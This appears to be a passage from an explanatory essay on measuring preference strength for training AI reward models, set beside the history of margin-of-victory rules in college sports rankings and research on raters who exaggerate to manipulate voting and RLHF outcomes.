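A single response time is a noisy measure of preference strength, even if the model is right. In the table, response times average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.82 when there is no gap, and 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.32 when the gap is 2. Many choices between equally preferred answers will therefore be quicker than a typical choice between clearly different ones.

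Caution also varies between people. Suppose a careful annotator requires twice as much evidence as a hasty one before choosing. At a gap of 1, she takes 1.93 units of time on average, while the hasty annotator takes 1.00 when he has no preference. Pooling their times would suggest that he has the stronger preference.

The recorded time also includes reading. Researchers often treat reading time as constant for pictures, but Sawarni and colleagues note that with language it may depend on the text. If two long answers take a minute to read and a few seconds to choose between, differences in reading time will obscure the differences in decision time that indicate preference strength. Fatigue and boredom also affect the recorded time, and people may hesitate longest over two options they value highly.

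### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to avoid these problems by using only the order of a signal, and only among similar comparisons. Their method has three steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing throughout each group. For response times, a group might hold one annotator's choices between answers of similar length.
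2. Order each group from the strongest signal to the weakest, which for response times means fastest first. Add a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the end.
3. Train the reward model so that its reward gaps fit this order.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It picks the first entry from the whole list with probability proportional to exp(gap), then the second from those that remain, and so on. For a quick choice with gap g₁ and a slow one with gap g₂, the probability of the correct order is

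exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

If the reward model puts the gaps at 1.7 and 0.5, this probability is 0.42. If it swaps them, the probability falls to 0.17 and the loss rises. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases. The dummy entry trains the model on the direction of each preference, because a comparison with a negative gap would tend to rank below it. A group with only one comparison gives exactly the Bradley–Terry loss.

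The ranking also changes which comparisons influence training most. Suppose the quick pair has a gap of 1.7 and the slow pair a gap of 0.5. The gradient widening each gap is 0.15 for the quick pair and 0.38 for the slow pair under the plain loss, but 0.33 and 0.17 under ResponseRank. ResponseRank therefore gives more weight to clear comparisons and less to close ones, much as the scaled loss does.

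Kaufmann and colleagues first simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. The gain was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the response times, with accuracy rising from 76.3% to 77.7%. A regression that used the raw times without adjusting for annotator speed reached 71.4%, which was worse than not using response times at all.

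### The test on real annotations

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. The dataset also records how long each annotation took. To imitate ordinary training data, Kaufmann and colleagues took the direction of each preference from one of the four annotations, chosen at random, and dropped ties. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model 30 times with each method, using a different random seed and data split each time.

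| Signal used for the ranking | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| One annotator's stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, agreement added 3.0 points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (more than four times the standard error of the difference). Stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

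Kaufmann and colleagues give two reasons for the weak result from stated strength. Self-reports are noisy, and the method can rank two comparisons only if their grades differ. Annotators said "slight" more often than "clear", so 33% of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different grade. For those, the method used only which option the annotator preferred.

A third reason is that the agreement signal used four people's answers and the stated-strength signal used one person's. The agreement score also includes the grades, so it is closer to an average grade than to a count of votes. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other answer and divides by four. Four slight preferences for the same answer score 0.5, while three clear preferences against one slight one score 0.625, even though only the first group is unanimous.

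The experiment therefore shows that four people's graded answers are more useful than one person's, not that agreement is a better signal than asking people how strongly they feel. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried counting slight preferences as 0.25 or 0.75, which made little difference, but a test of agreement alone would have to give every vote the same weight.

Agreement scores take more values than a two-level grade, so they allowed longer rankings, averaging 4.6 comparisons. Accuracy rose with ranking length, though even rankings of two comparisons beat the plain loss. The form of the loss also mattered. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as soft labels instead of ranking by them, the gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.5 points and not significant.

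Response time did no better than a random order, and both scored about 5 points below the plain loss. A ranking loss trains the model to fit whatever order it is given, so an uninformative signal does harm. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's times are unsuitable because they include the time spent grading the preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and giving reasons. For the typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement. Comparing only answers of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Response times might still be useful when annotators choose between short answers with a single click, but this dataset can't be used to test that.

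### What agreement costs

With 70% of the training pairs, the agreement method scored 53.1 on RewardBench 2, slightly higher than the plain loss did with all of them. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a saving of about 30% in preference pairs. But 70 pairs with four annotations each require 280 annotations, 2.8 times as many as 100 pairs with one each.

That can be worthwhile if suitable pairs are scarce, or if a developer already collects several annotations per pair for quality control, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2. Otherwise the developer could use the extra 180 annotations to label new pairs, an alternative Kaufmann and colleagues did not test. Using all the pairs instead of half raised the plain loss's score from 46.2 to 52.6, but the last tenth of the data added nothing, so it's hard to guess what four times as many pairs would achieve.

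### Asking which preference is stronger

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) replace the grade with another comparison. An annotator who prefers A to B on one prompt and C to D on another also judges which preference is stronger. This approach resembles MACBETH, a method from decision analysis that builds a numerical scale from people's judgements about differences.

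If the preference for A over B is stronger, its reward gap should be at least as large as the gap between C and D. The loss is

−log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap)

This is the margin loss, with the model's own gap for the weaker pair as the margin. Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If the gap is 2 for the stronger pair and 1.5 for the weaker pair, the gradient on the stronger pair's gap has size 0.38, compared with 0.12 under the plain loss.

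Chittepu and colleagues apply this loss to DPO. They limit the floor to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because unlimited floors made training unstable.

They also compare two ways of choosing the questions. Random sampling pairs preferences at random. Iterative sampling matches every preference with a fixed number of weaker ones, usually two. The choice matters because the loss trains only the stronger member of each pair. With random sampling and twice as many questions as preferences, each preference in the strongest tenth would be used for training nearly four times on average, and each in the weakest tenth about 0.2 times. Random sampling therefore gives strong preferences more weight as well as higher floors.

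The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored each answer. Score differences determined which preference counted as stronger and supplied the margins and weights for the competing methods. The table gives average results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over six seeds. The win rate is against plain DPO, with a larger reward model as the judge.

| Method | Test pairs ranked correctly | RewardBench | Win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
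|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – | 11.7% |
| Score differences as margins | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score differences as weights | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |

Random sampling produced the best text, although its lead over score margins in win rate is within the reported uncertainty. That is still a good result, because random sampling used only the order of the differences, while score margins used their sizes. Iterative sampling ranked far more test pairs correctly but produced worse text. Its extra correct rankings were mostly on weak preferences, and it did worse on strong ones. A developer who judged these models by ranking accuracy alone would choose the wrong one for writing answers.

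The high accuracy of iterative sampling also doesn't seem to come from the new labels. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped each label with probability one half, so that it carried no information about which preference was stronger, the iterative model's accuracy rose slightly. They attribute the original gain to the way this method samples weak preferences. Flipping the labels would strengthen that effect, since it turns more of the weaker preferences into training examples. But the win rates of both versions fell, so the labels did contain information that helped the models write better answers.

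In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 answered the new question for random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. It called 7.9% of the pairs ties, and its answers on the rest matched the order of the UltraFeedback scores 75.4% of the time. Ranking accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 62.8% for plain DPO, and the RewardBench scores were all close. The win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for score margins. On AlpacaEval, the lead over score margins was 0.7 points, well within the uncertainty.

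Some of that gain may come from longer training, since asking two questions per preference doubles the number of training steps. When Chittepu and colleagues trained the other methods for twice as long on the full dataset, none of them caught up. But extra steps may matter more when data are scarce. In a test with 7,500 preferences, random sampling won 77% of the time with four or eight questions per preference, compared with 60% for score margins. With one question per preference, and so the same number of steps, it won only 57% of the time.

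No human annotator answered the new question in any of these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that people compare more reliably than they score, but say that it only motivates their design. Each question involves two prompts and four answers, so at two questions per preference, an annotator who had seen none of them before would read eight answers in addition to the original two. This is much more work than adding a grade or a payment to an ordinary comparison.

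The extra reading could be worthwhile because the question asks annotators to compare improvements on different prompts, which ordinary win–loss data never include. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, an annotator could say that avoiding the medical error matters more than either stylistic improvement. That wouldn't show whether it matters more than both together. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 proof by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that the order of differences can determine a numerical scale, apart from its zero and unit, but only if the items are varied enough and the judgements are consistent.

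### Margins from a trained reward model

A reward model scores both answers in a pair, so a developer can use the gap between one model's scores as the margin for training the next. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic dataset, each time in a different random order. They used the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores as the preference strength. For about 25% of the training pairs, this average was negative, meaning the models on average scored the rejected answer higher.

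These gaps are a good guide to whether a label is reliable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted a validation set by average gap and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% where the gaps were near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 with the most negative gaps. But as with votes, agreement on the winner doesn't establish that the gaps measure preference strength.

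Using the gaps as margins raised accuracy, but the model still overfitted to wrong labels. Like the plain model's, its results fluctuated on validation pairs labelled by GPT-4. Flipping or softening the suspect labels gave steadier results and more stable reinforcement learning. The average gap was more useful for finding wrong labels than for setting margins.

The margins can't contain new information about people's preferences if the models that produced them learned from the same labels. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer x to y, and the first reward model has learned the matching reward gap of 2. Labels in favour of x then get a margin of 2, and labels in favour of y get −2. The margin loss is lowest when the new model's gap exceeds the margin of 2 by another 2, so the new gap is 4. The same happens to every pair, so with enough data the margins only double the reward scale. With less data,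 they also change how much each pair influences training.

A reward model can still extract information that a single label doesn't show. It can identify a label as a probable mistake by comparing it with the labels on similar pairs and by using knowledge from its original training on text. But the next reward model could learn the same regularities directly from the dataset.

Margins add information beyond the win–loss labels if the model that supplies them learned from other data. Chittepu and colleagues describe a 2024 method, DPO with an offset, that uses a reward model to label the pairs and set the margins. If that reward model learned from other comparisons, its margins include some of what it learned. Chittepu and colleagues' experiments with score margins used a special case of this method, which improved on plain DPO because the scores came from outside the win–loss labels.

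An outside model's mistakes also affect the margins it assigns. If it favours long answers, it will tend to assign the largest margins to pairs in which the winner is much longer. Averaging ten models doesn't remove a bias that all ten learned from the same annotators.

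## What happened when sports rankings rewarded large margins?

The margin on a scoreboard is exact, unlike a grade given by a person, but the players decide how large it is. A team that knows a ranking counts points has a reason to keep scoring after it has won the game. US college football officials were worried enough about this to remove margins from the sport's official computer rankings.

### The Bowl Championship Series

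College football's top division had no playoff, so from 1998 its main conferences used a formula called the Bowl Championship Series (BCS) to choose the two teams for the national title game. The formula combined polls of journalists and of coaches, each team's record, the strength of its schedule and an average of several computer rankings. According to Sports Illustrated's *Compute This*, seven of the eight computer rankings in December 2000 counted margins of victory, and one, the Dunkel Index, relied on them heavily. The organisers had not decided how much margins should matter.

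In 2001 Bowl Championship Series (BCS) officials told the rankers either to ignore scores or to cap margins at 21 points, as Wesley Colley recalls in *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method*. Colley's own ranking uses only wins and losses. The officials also dropped the Dunkel Index and the New York Times ranking. The newspaper had refused to change its formula, which already scaled back runaway wins. Richard Billingsley, who had gradually cut the weight of margins in his ranking from 40% to 5%, now removed them altogether. Kenneth Massey made a separate version of his ratings without margins. That left four rankings that counted margins and four that ignored them, as Palm recounts in *The BCS Era*.

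In 2001 the eight computer rankings were evenly split on whether to use margins, and Oregon's results showed how much the choice mattered. Oregon finished the regular season with ten wins and one loss and was second in both polls, but it had won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown. The four rankings without margins placed it second or third, and the four with margins placed it between sixth and eighth, as Rosenblatt (2002) reports in *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula*. The BCS discarded each team's best and worst computer rankings and added the average of the other six to the team's total, where lower was better. Oregon's average was 4.8, but it would have been 3 under the rankings without margins alone.

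That was a large difference in a year when 0.05 points separated second place from third. Oregon finished fourth, while Nebraska, which was fourth in the polls, went to the title game and lost 37–14 to Miami.

In June 2002 the organisers banned margins from the computer rankings, saying they wanted to stop teams from running up the score to improve their position. The BCS coordinator, Mike Tranghese, added that neither coaches nor athletic directors wanted margins to count. Herman Matthews and David Rothman refused to change their formulas and left the BCS. Jeff Sagarin created a new ranking without margins for the BCS, and the New York Times returned after a consultant took margins out of its formula.

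Palm says the ban was also meant to prevent another case like that of Oregon, which would have finished second in 2001 under the new formula. The ban addressed both the complaint that margins tempt teams to run up the score and the separate complaint that they penalise a team for winning narrowly.

Sagarin still objected eight years later. "You're throwing away information," he said in the Associated Press' *Throw Out The Scores?* (2010). The organisers' executive director, Bill Hancock, didn't dispute this, but said the conference commissioners had decided "the price was too high in terms of sportsmanship".

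The ban could hurt strong teams in weak conferences the most. Sagarin ranked Boise State fifth when he used scores and 13th when he didn't. Auburn, which had played stronger opponents and won several close games, was 15th with scores and first without them. Theory predicts this kind of gap, because a win over a much weaker opponent gives little information about the winner's strength. But the two sets of rankings don't show which was more accurate, and Sagarin preferred to combine them.

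### Did teams run up the score?

Colley writes that counting scores had led teams to run up the score against weaker opponents, but he offers no data. Lopsided results don't prove this, because a much stronger team can win by 40 points without trying to widen the margin. On one Saturday in November 2001, the top five contenders for the title outscored their opponents 267–30. The Los Angeles Times' *If You're Keeping Score at Home, You Must Be Tired* presented this as a sign that the new limits on margins had failed. It also reports that Florida, which won 71–13, had taken out its starting quarterback when it led 44–0.

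The polls gave coaches a reason to pursue large margins whether or not the computer rankings counted them. Miami won 38–0 that Saturday, perhaps after easing off, and its lead over Nebraska in the coaches' poll shrank from 32 points to 23. Computer rankings made up only a quarter of the BCS formula in 2002, and by 2010 polls made up two-thirds of it. Roy Kramer, a conference commissioner, said in 2001 that he thought running up the score had influenced the polls more than the computer rankings.

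Some of the most criticised examples came after the ban. In the 2008 season, Oklahoma scored 45 fourth-quarter points across two games on its way to the title game. Florida kicked a field goal against Miami while leading 23–3 with 25 seconds left. The Sports Economist's *College Coaches Running up the Score* quotes the ESPN writer Pat Forde, who pointed out that Florida then gained points in both polls. The article adds that many coaches earned bonuses for reaching the major bowl games.

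Florida might have gained those points without the field goal. Logan (2007), in *Whoa, Nellie! Empirical Tests of College Football's Conventional Wisdom*, studied 25 prominent teams over 25 years of the journalists' poll and found that winning by a large margin brought a negligible benefit, though losing by a large margin hurt. Logan concludes that teams have little incentive to run up the score. That conclusion may be too strong, because voters might reward a team for winning by more than they expected, and they may already expect a 30-point win over a weak opponent.

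Coaches may also act on what they believe voters want, even if they are wrong. Oklahoma's coach, Bob Stoops, admitted in 2010 that he had tried to hold down the score at the end of a loss to Missouri so that voters wouldn't see a more lopsided result. This is direct evidence that a coach managed a margin with the rankings in mind, but his concern was the voters and not the computer rankings, which had ignored margins for eight years.

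There is little evidence on whether the ban changed how teams played, and both sides argued from individual games. A good test would compare how many late points teams scored in games they had already effectively won, before and after 2002, separating title contenders from teams with no chance of the title. Only the contenders had much to gain from larger margins, so if their late scoring fell and the other teams' did not, the computer rankings had probably encouraged it.

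### Caps, logarithms and discounts

A ranking can use margins without giving full credit for every extra touchdown. The table compares four ways of doing this:

- The cap counts any win by more than 21 points as a 21-point win, as the BCS allowed in 2001.
- The logarithm is ln(1 + margin), which grows more slowly as the margin increases.
- The probability method follows Massey Ratings (2019), which converts each score into the chance that the winner is really the better team. A 27–24 win might count as 58% and a 45–14 win as 98%. Both figures fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the table counts how far the probability exceeds 50%.
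- The discount multiplies the margin by a weight that is smaller for weaker opponents. In this invented version, the weight halves for every 14 points by which the ratings favour the winner, and they favour this winner by 28.

The logarithm and probability rows are scaled so that a 7-point win is worth 7.

| Method | 7-point win | 21-point win | 49-point win | Gain from stretching a 42-point win to 49 |
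|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin | 7 | 21 | 49 | 7 |
| Cap at 21 | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Logarithm | 7 | 10.4 | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 7 | 16.3 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Discount for a weak opponent | 1.8 | 5.3 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

The last column measures the incentive to run up the score. The cap removes this incentive once a team is 21 points ahead, but a team leading by 14 still gets full credit for another touchdown. The logarithm reduces the incentive at every margin, but it gives a 7-point win more than half the value of a 49-point win. The discount works best against weak opponents, where running up the score is easiest, and does nothing when the teams are evenly matched.

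Colley also mentions the option of subtracting the square roots of the two scores, which oddly makes a 7–0 win worth almost four times as much as a 28–21 win.

Capping the margin discards much less information than banning it. If margins vary normally with a standard deviation of 13 points, a 21-point cap keeps about 98% of the information in the margin when the teams are even, and about 70% when one is 26 points better. A win–loss record keeps 64% and 13% in the same two cases. These figures assume that the model treats a capped result as "21 points or more". If it treats the result as exactly 21, it will underrate strong teams with weak schedules. A team that is 28 points better than its opponents would average a capped margin of only about 19.

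Tests on real games also suggest that the largest margins add little to predictions. In G-Elo's NFL test, separating narrow wins from large ones at 10 points worked as well as using seven classes. KenPom, Ken Pomeroy's college basketball ratings site, began giving less weight to wins that were both expected and lopsided, so beating a very weak team by 60 points instead of 30 would make little difference to a rating. Over 11 past seasons, the average error in predicting February and March games fell from 8.33 points to 8.25. Pomeroy tuned the method before reporting this result, which may explain part of the small gain, but giving these wins less weight didn't make the predictions much worse.

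The size of a cap matters, however. As *Improving upon NBA point-differential rankings* (2019) points out, capping every margin at one point leaves only wins and losses. Feldman warns that a cap set too high encourages teams to run up the score while adding little predictive information. He recommends testing the cap separately in each sport.

The lacrosse ranking Powerwise caps margins at seven goals, a number its designers "picked intuitively", according to *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* (2025). Feldman puts the average margin in men's college lacrosse at about six goals. If the margins roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of games would exceed the cap.

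### Basketball's NET ranking

College basketball has tried both capping margins and measuring them differently. In the 2018–19 season, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) introduced the NCAA Evaluation Tool (NET) to help a committee choose teams for the men's national tournament. NET replaced an index based only on wins and losses, and it originally included the scoring margin, capped at 10 points per game. Margins in men's games averaged 12 to 16 points, so probably more than half of results reached the cap.

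The NCAA dropped this component for the 2020–21 season. The NCAA's *How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?* (McGuire, 2025) explains that NET now combines a measure of results with "adjusted net efficiency", which is a team's points per possession minus its opponents' points per possession, adjusted for opponent strength and game location. McGuire says that scoring margin is no longer a factor and that NET does not encourage running up the score.

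The two teams in a basketball game have almost the same number of possessions, so net efficiency is roughly the margin divided by that number. In February 2025, Colorado's women beat Arizona State 89–54. If each team had 70 possessions, Colorado scored 1.27 points per possession and allowed 0.77. The difference is 0.50, which is the 35-point margin divided by 70. Measuring efficiency stops fast-paced teams from looking better just because their games have more possessions, but it still rewards a larger margin.

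Colorado rose from 65th to 57th in NET the next day, and its own coach objected to being rewarded for a blowout. The Next (2025) reports several similar complaints. Seton Hall fell from 57th to 71st after its coach rested his best players to avoid injuries and the team lost to Connecticut by 60 points. Harvard finished third in the Ivy League but ranked above both teams that finished ahead of it, after beating weak opponents by as much as 60 points. Rick Nixon of the NCAA replied that no team could run up the score in all 32 games, and that NET was only one of the committee's 11 criteria.

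A jump in rank after one game is weak evidence of how much the margin counted, because other teams' results also change the ranking, and teams in the middle of the ranking may have almost equal ratings. The formula is better evidence that margins still matter, but the NCAA's explanation doesn't give their weight.

Most of the coaches who spoke to The Next said they usually resisted the temptation to run up the score because they didn't want to tire or injure their best players. Baylor's coach rested her starters for almost all of the fourth quarter at Colorado, and a 38-point lead shrank to 22. But Columbia's coach said that any coach who denied thinking about NET would be lying, especially one whose team was close to missing the tournament.

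The argument continued in the men's game in February 2026, when a Utah State player scored a late basket against Memphis in a game his team had already won, and the Memphis coach objected. On3's *How the NCAA's analytic formulas allow college basketball teams to game the system* reports that some coaches now hesitate to give reserves the last 90 seconds of a rout, because an empty possession lowers the team's efficiency. It also points out that one possession hardly matters. Over 31 games with 70 possessions each, an extra basket improves net efficiency by only about 0.09 points per 100 possessions. Resting the starters for a whole quarter can lower efficiency much more, since the 16 points that came off Baylor's lead equal eight late baskets.

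### The best team and the most deserving one

Some rankings would have a reason to leave out margins even if nobody ran up the score. Feldman distinguishes the best team, which is the most likely to win future games, from the most deserving team, which has earned the strongest record so far. Margins help identify the best team because they are evidence of strength, but they may be irrelevant to which team is most deserving, since a one-point win counts as a full win under the rules of the sport.

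Massey defended the ban on these grounds. He agreed with Sagarin that a more comprehensive rating would include scores, but he thought the BCS was supposed to find the teams that most deserved to play for the title. By that standard, Oregon had a strong claim in 2001 even if several other teams were better, as the rankings that used margins indicated. Capping the margin or taking its logarithm wouldn't answer this objection, because a narrow win would still earn less credit than a larger one.

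The same disagreement arose over Miami University in Ohio, whose men's basketball team won its first 29 games of the 2025–26 season but still wasn't certain of a place in the national tournament (Front Office Sports, *Why Miami (Ohio) Isn't a Lock for NCAA Tournament, Even at 29–0*, 2026). The NCAA's *Official Championship Procedures* tell the committee to select the "best" teams from those that haven't qualified by winning their conference tournaments. But the men's committee consults both predictive ratings and measures of past results. Feldman notes that it relies more on results when choosing teams and more on predictive ratings when seeding them, which means arranging the bracket so that the strongest teams don't meet too early.

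Margins can still help identify the most deserving team, because the value of a win depends on the opponent's strength. *Technical Overview of Safe3Step (S3S)* (Feldman and Bomparola, 2025) describes a lacrosse ranking that estimates each team's strength from scores but awards points based only on who won and how strong the opponent was. A team gets 25 points for beating the top-rated team and 0 for losing to it. For any other opponent, both figures fall by the number of goals by which that opponent is weaker than the top team. In the 2025 season, Duke was two goals weaker than top-rated Notre Dame, so a team got 23 points for beating Duke and −2 for losing to it, before an adjustment for home advantage.

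Under this system, a team gains nothing directly from a larger margin. Running up the score may even make the win worth slightly less, because it lowers the opponent's estimated strength.

Feldman and Bomparola say that their ranking never punishes a team for winning, but a win can lower a team's adjusted total. To compare teams that have played different numbers of games, the ranking converts each team's points to a 16-game season. Virginia earned 217.69 points in 14 games, which converts to 249. If it had also beaten the weakest team in the division, it would have earned almost no extra points, and its converted total would have fallen to about 232. Teams would have little reason to run up the score under this system, but they could gain by avoiding weak opponents.

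## Can a rater gain by exaggerating, and what prevents it?

If a developer averages people's grades, a rater can gain by exaggerating hers, and doing so takes no effort. If she slightly prefers one answer, she can report that it is much better. The analogy with sport fails here because a football team has to score more points to get a larger margin. That tires its best players, and a weak team can't win by 40 even if it tries. Even when a team runs up the score, the margin is still some evidence of its strength.

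Suppose three raters compare answers x and y on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive grades favour x.

| Reported grades | Average | Winner by average | Winner by majority | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | +0.33 | x | x | +1 |
| +1, +1, −3 | −0.33 | y | x | +1 |
| +3, +3, −3 | +1.00 | x | x | +3 |

If the true grades are +1, +1 and −1, the third rater can reverse the result by reporting −3. A majority vote or a median would prevent this. But if her true grade is −3, she loses more from x than the other two gain together, and both rules pick the wrong answer. The reports are +1, +1 and −3 in either case, so a rule that uses only these three numbers must choose the same winner both times. It therefore can't both protect against exaggeration and respond to strong preferences.

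If all three raters exaggerate, averaging their ratings gives the same winner as a majority vote, and the developer gets only win–loss data from a graded question.

### Overstatement in elections

Voting theorists know this problem from score voting, where voters give every candidate a score and the highest total wins. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example with 99 voters and scores from 0 to 100. If 98 voters put A one point above B, and the last voter gives A 0 and B 100, B wins by two points.

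Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, study elections in which every voter is strategic. They call a ballot extremal if it isn't a blend of other available ballots and doesn't treat all the candidates alike. They find that in large elections, two voting rules that add up points are strategically equivalent if they share the same extremal ballots. Score voting therefore becomes equivalent to approval voting, in which a voter can only approve or not approve each candidate.

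A voter in a large election can gain by exaggerating because one ballot matters only if two candidates are almost tied, and its chance of tipping the result is proportional to the difference between the scores she gives them. A 100-point difference therefore helps her favourite ten times as much as a 10-point difference. *Overstating*, a working paper on the same question, adds that voters in small electorates need not overstate. A reward model usually learns from thousands of comparisons, so a single grade has a small and roughly proportional effect, like a ballot in a large election.

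*Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) argues that voters should be free to give intermediate scores, even when these are bad tactics. Some people would instead allow only the lowest and highest scores, since not everyone would think to exaggerate.

Real voters don't behave quite as the theory predicts. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people scored the candidates during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. Different scales could produce different results, partly because negative grades have a symbolic power that affects some candidates more than others. A purely strategic voter would treat a scale from −1 to 1 the same as one from 0 to 2, because adding a point to every score doesn't change the result. But these ballots didn't elect anyone, so the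 participants had little reason to be strategic.

### Exaggerating without a grading scale

Raters can exaggerate even without a grading scale, because win–loss labels also carry intensity through how often people choose each answer. Suppose two raters prefer x to y by 0.5 and a third prefers y by 0.5. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two choose x 62% of the time and the third chooses it 38% of the time, so x wins 54% of the comparisons overall. If the third rater exaggerates by always choosing y, x wins only 41%, and the reward model ranks y above x.

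Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the labeler in their model of RLHF. Each labeler reports a set of preferences, and her labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for those preferences. If she multiplies her true preferences by 2, the trained model suits her better, and multiplying them by 3 is better still. Each further increase helps her by a smaller amount, but it always helps, so she has no best report.

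A labeler exaggerates as much as possible when she always chooses her favourite. Once every labeler does this, nobody can exaggerate further, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF becomes strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. But RLHF also loses information about how strongly each labeler prefers her favourite, which she would otherwise reveal by how often she chose it.

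Whether a labeler can exaggerate in this way depends on why her choices vary. If she sometimes picks the worse answer because she misjudges it, she can't become more decisive at will. If she knows which answer she prefers, she follows the instructions by always choosing it. The theorem therefore describes a loss of information that could happen without dishonesty.

The proof also assumes that the trained model chooses between the same kinds of pairs it saw in training and picks each answer with its Bradley–Terry probability. A system that always gives the top-scoring answer is easier to manipulate. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that annotators can gain by misreporting because a standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate.

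Suppose three raters rank the answers x, y, z and two rank them y, x, z. If every rater always picks the answer they prefer, x wins 60% of its comparisons with y and all of those with z, so it averages 80%, while y averages 70%. If the two raters who favour y misreport only their comparison of x with z, saying that z, which everyone ranks last, is better, the average for x falls to 60% and y comes first.

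### One labeler against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelers can manipulate two existing methods for combining different people's preferences. In one example, each of two labelers cares about only one feature of an answer, say detail for the first and warmth for the second. Answer x scores ½ on both features, while answer y scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. The total benefit is 1 for x and ¾ for y, so a system that maximizes total benefit picks x if both labelers report honestly.

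The first labeler then claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. Her reported benefit from x drops to zero, the reported totals become ½ for x and ¾ for y, and the system picks y. Her actual benefit rises from ½ to ¾.

In the worst case, one labeler can destroy almost all of the benefit to the group by exaggerating. This can happen when she slightly prefers an answer that is useless to everyone else. To get it chosen, she pretends to care as much as the system allows about a feature that the answer has in abundance but that nobody, including her, values. The harm is bounded because the model bounds everyone's rewards.

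This example depends on the other labelers having weak preferences. Their combined preference for the good answer is only as strong as the maximum one person can report. With 100 labelers, each of the other 99 would use about 1% of the available range. If their preferences were twice as strong, the manipulation would fail.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others. An eleventh answer is everybody's second choice and is worth almost 1 to each of them, or nearly 10 in total. By a classic theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one person's choice, choose between two fixed answers, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. With enough possible answers,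 such a rule will hardly ever pick the shared second choice, and a typical result is worth only about 1 in total.

The theorem applies when there are at least three possible answers and people may rank them in any order. With only two answers, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, as in the example with three raters.

### Medians and majority votes

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around their own impossibility result by assuming that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that a model can adjust every feature independently. Their method estimates each labeler's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the worst-case medians consistent with the data.

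The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can let a labeler gain slightly by misreporting. The bound on that gain halves when each labeler provides four times as many comparisons. The bound on the estimation error also grows with the number of labelers, so keeping that bound constant while doubling the number of labelers would require four times as many comparisons from each of them.

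The assumption that features are independent is also strong, since a model can't make an answer both as short as possible and as detailed as possible. Where the assumption holds, only the sign of each median matters, because the best model maximises every feature with a positive weight and minimises every feature with a negative weight. With perfect data, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so it discards the strength of people's preferences just as binarising does.

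Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this loss disappears as the number of labelers grows, because the median approaches the mean. That is true if preferences are distributed symmetrically, but they claim to prove it for a much wider class that includes skewed distributions. If two-thirds of labelers give a feature a weight of +1 and one-third give it −3, the median stays at +1 and the mean at −0.33 however many labelers take part.

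Taking the median of separate scores gives weaker protection than taking the median grade for a pair. Suppose A's median score is 60 and B's is 55, and a voter who prefers B would honestly give A 65. If she gives A 0 instead and the next score below 60 is 50, A's median falls to 50 and B wins. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* points out that exaggeration can't help a voter who already scores her favourite above its median and the rival below its median.

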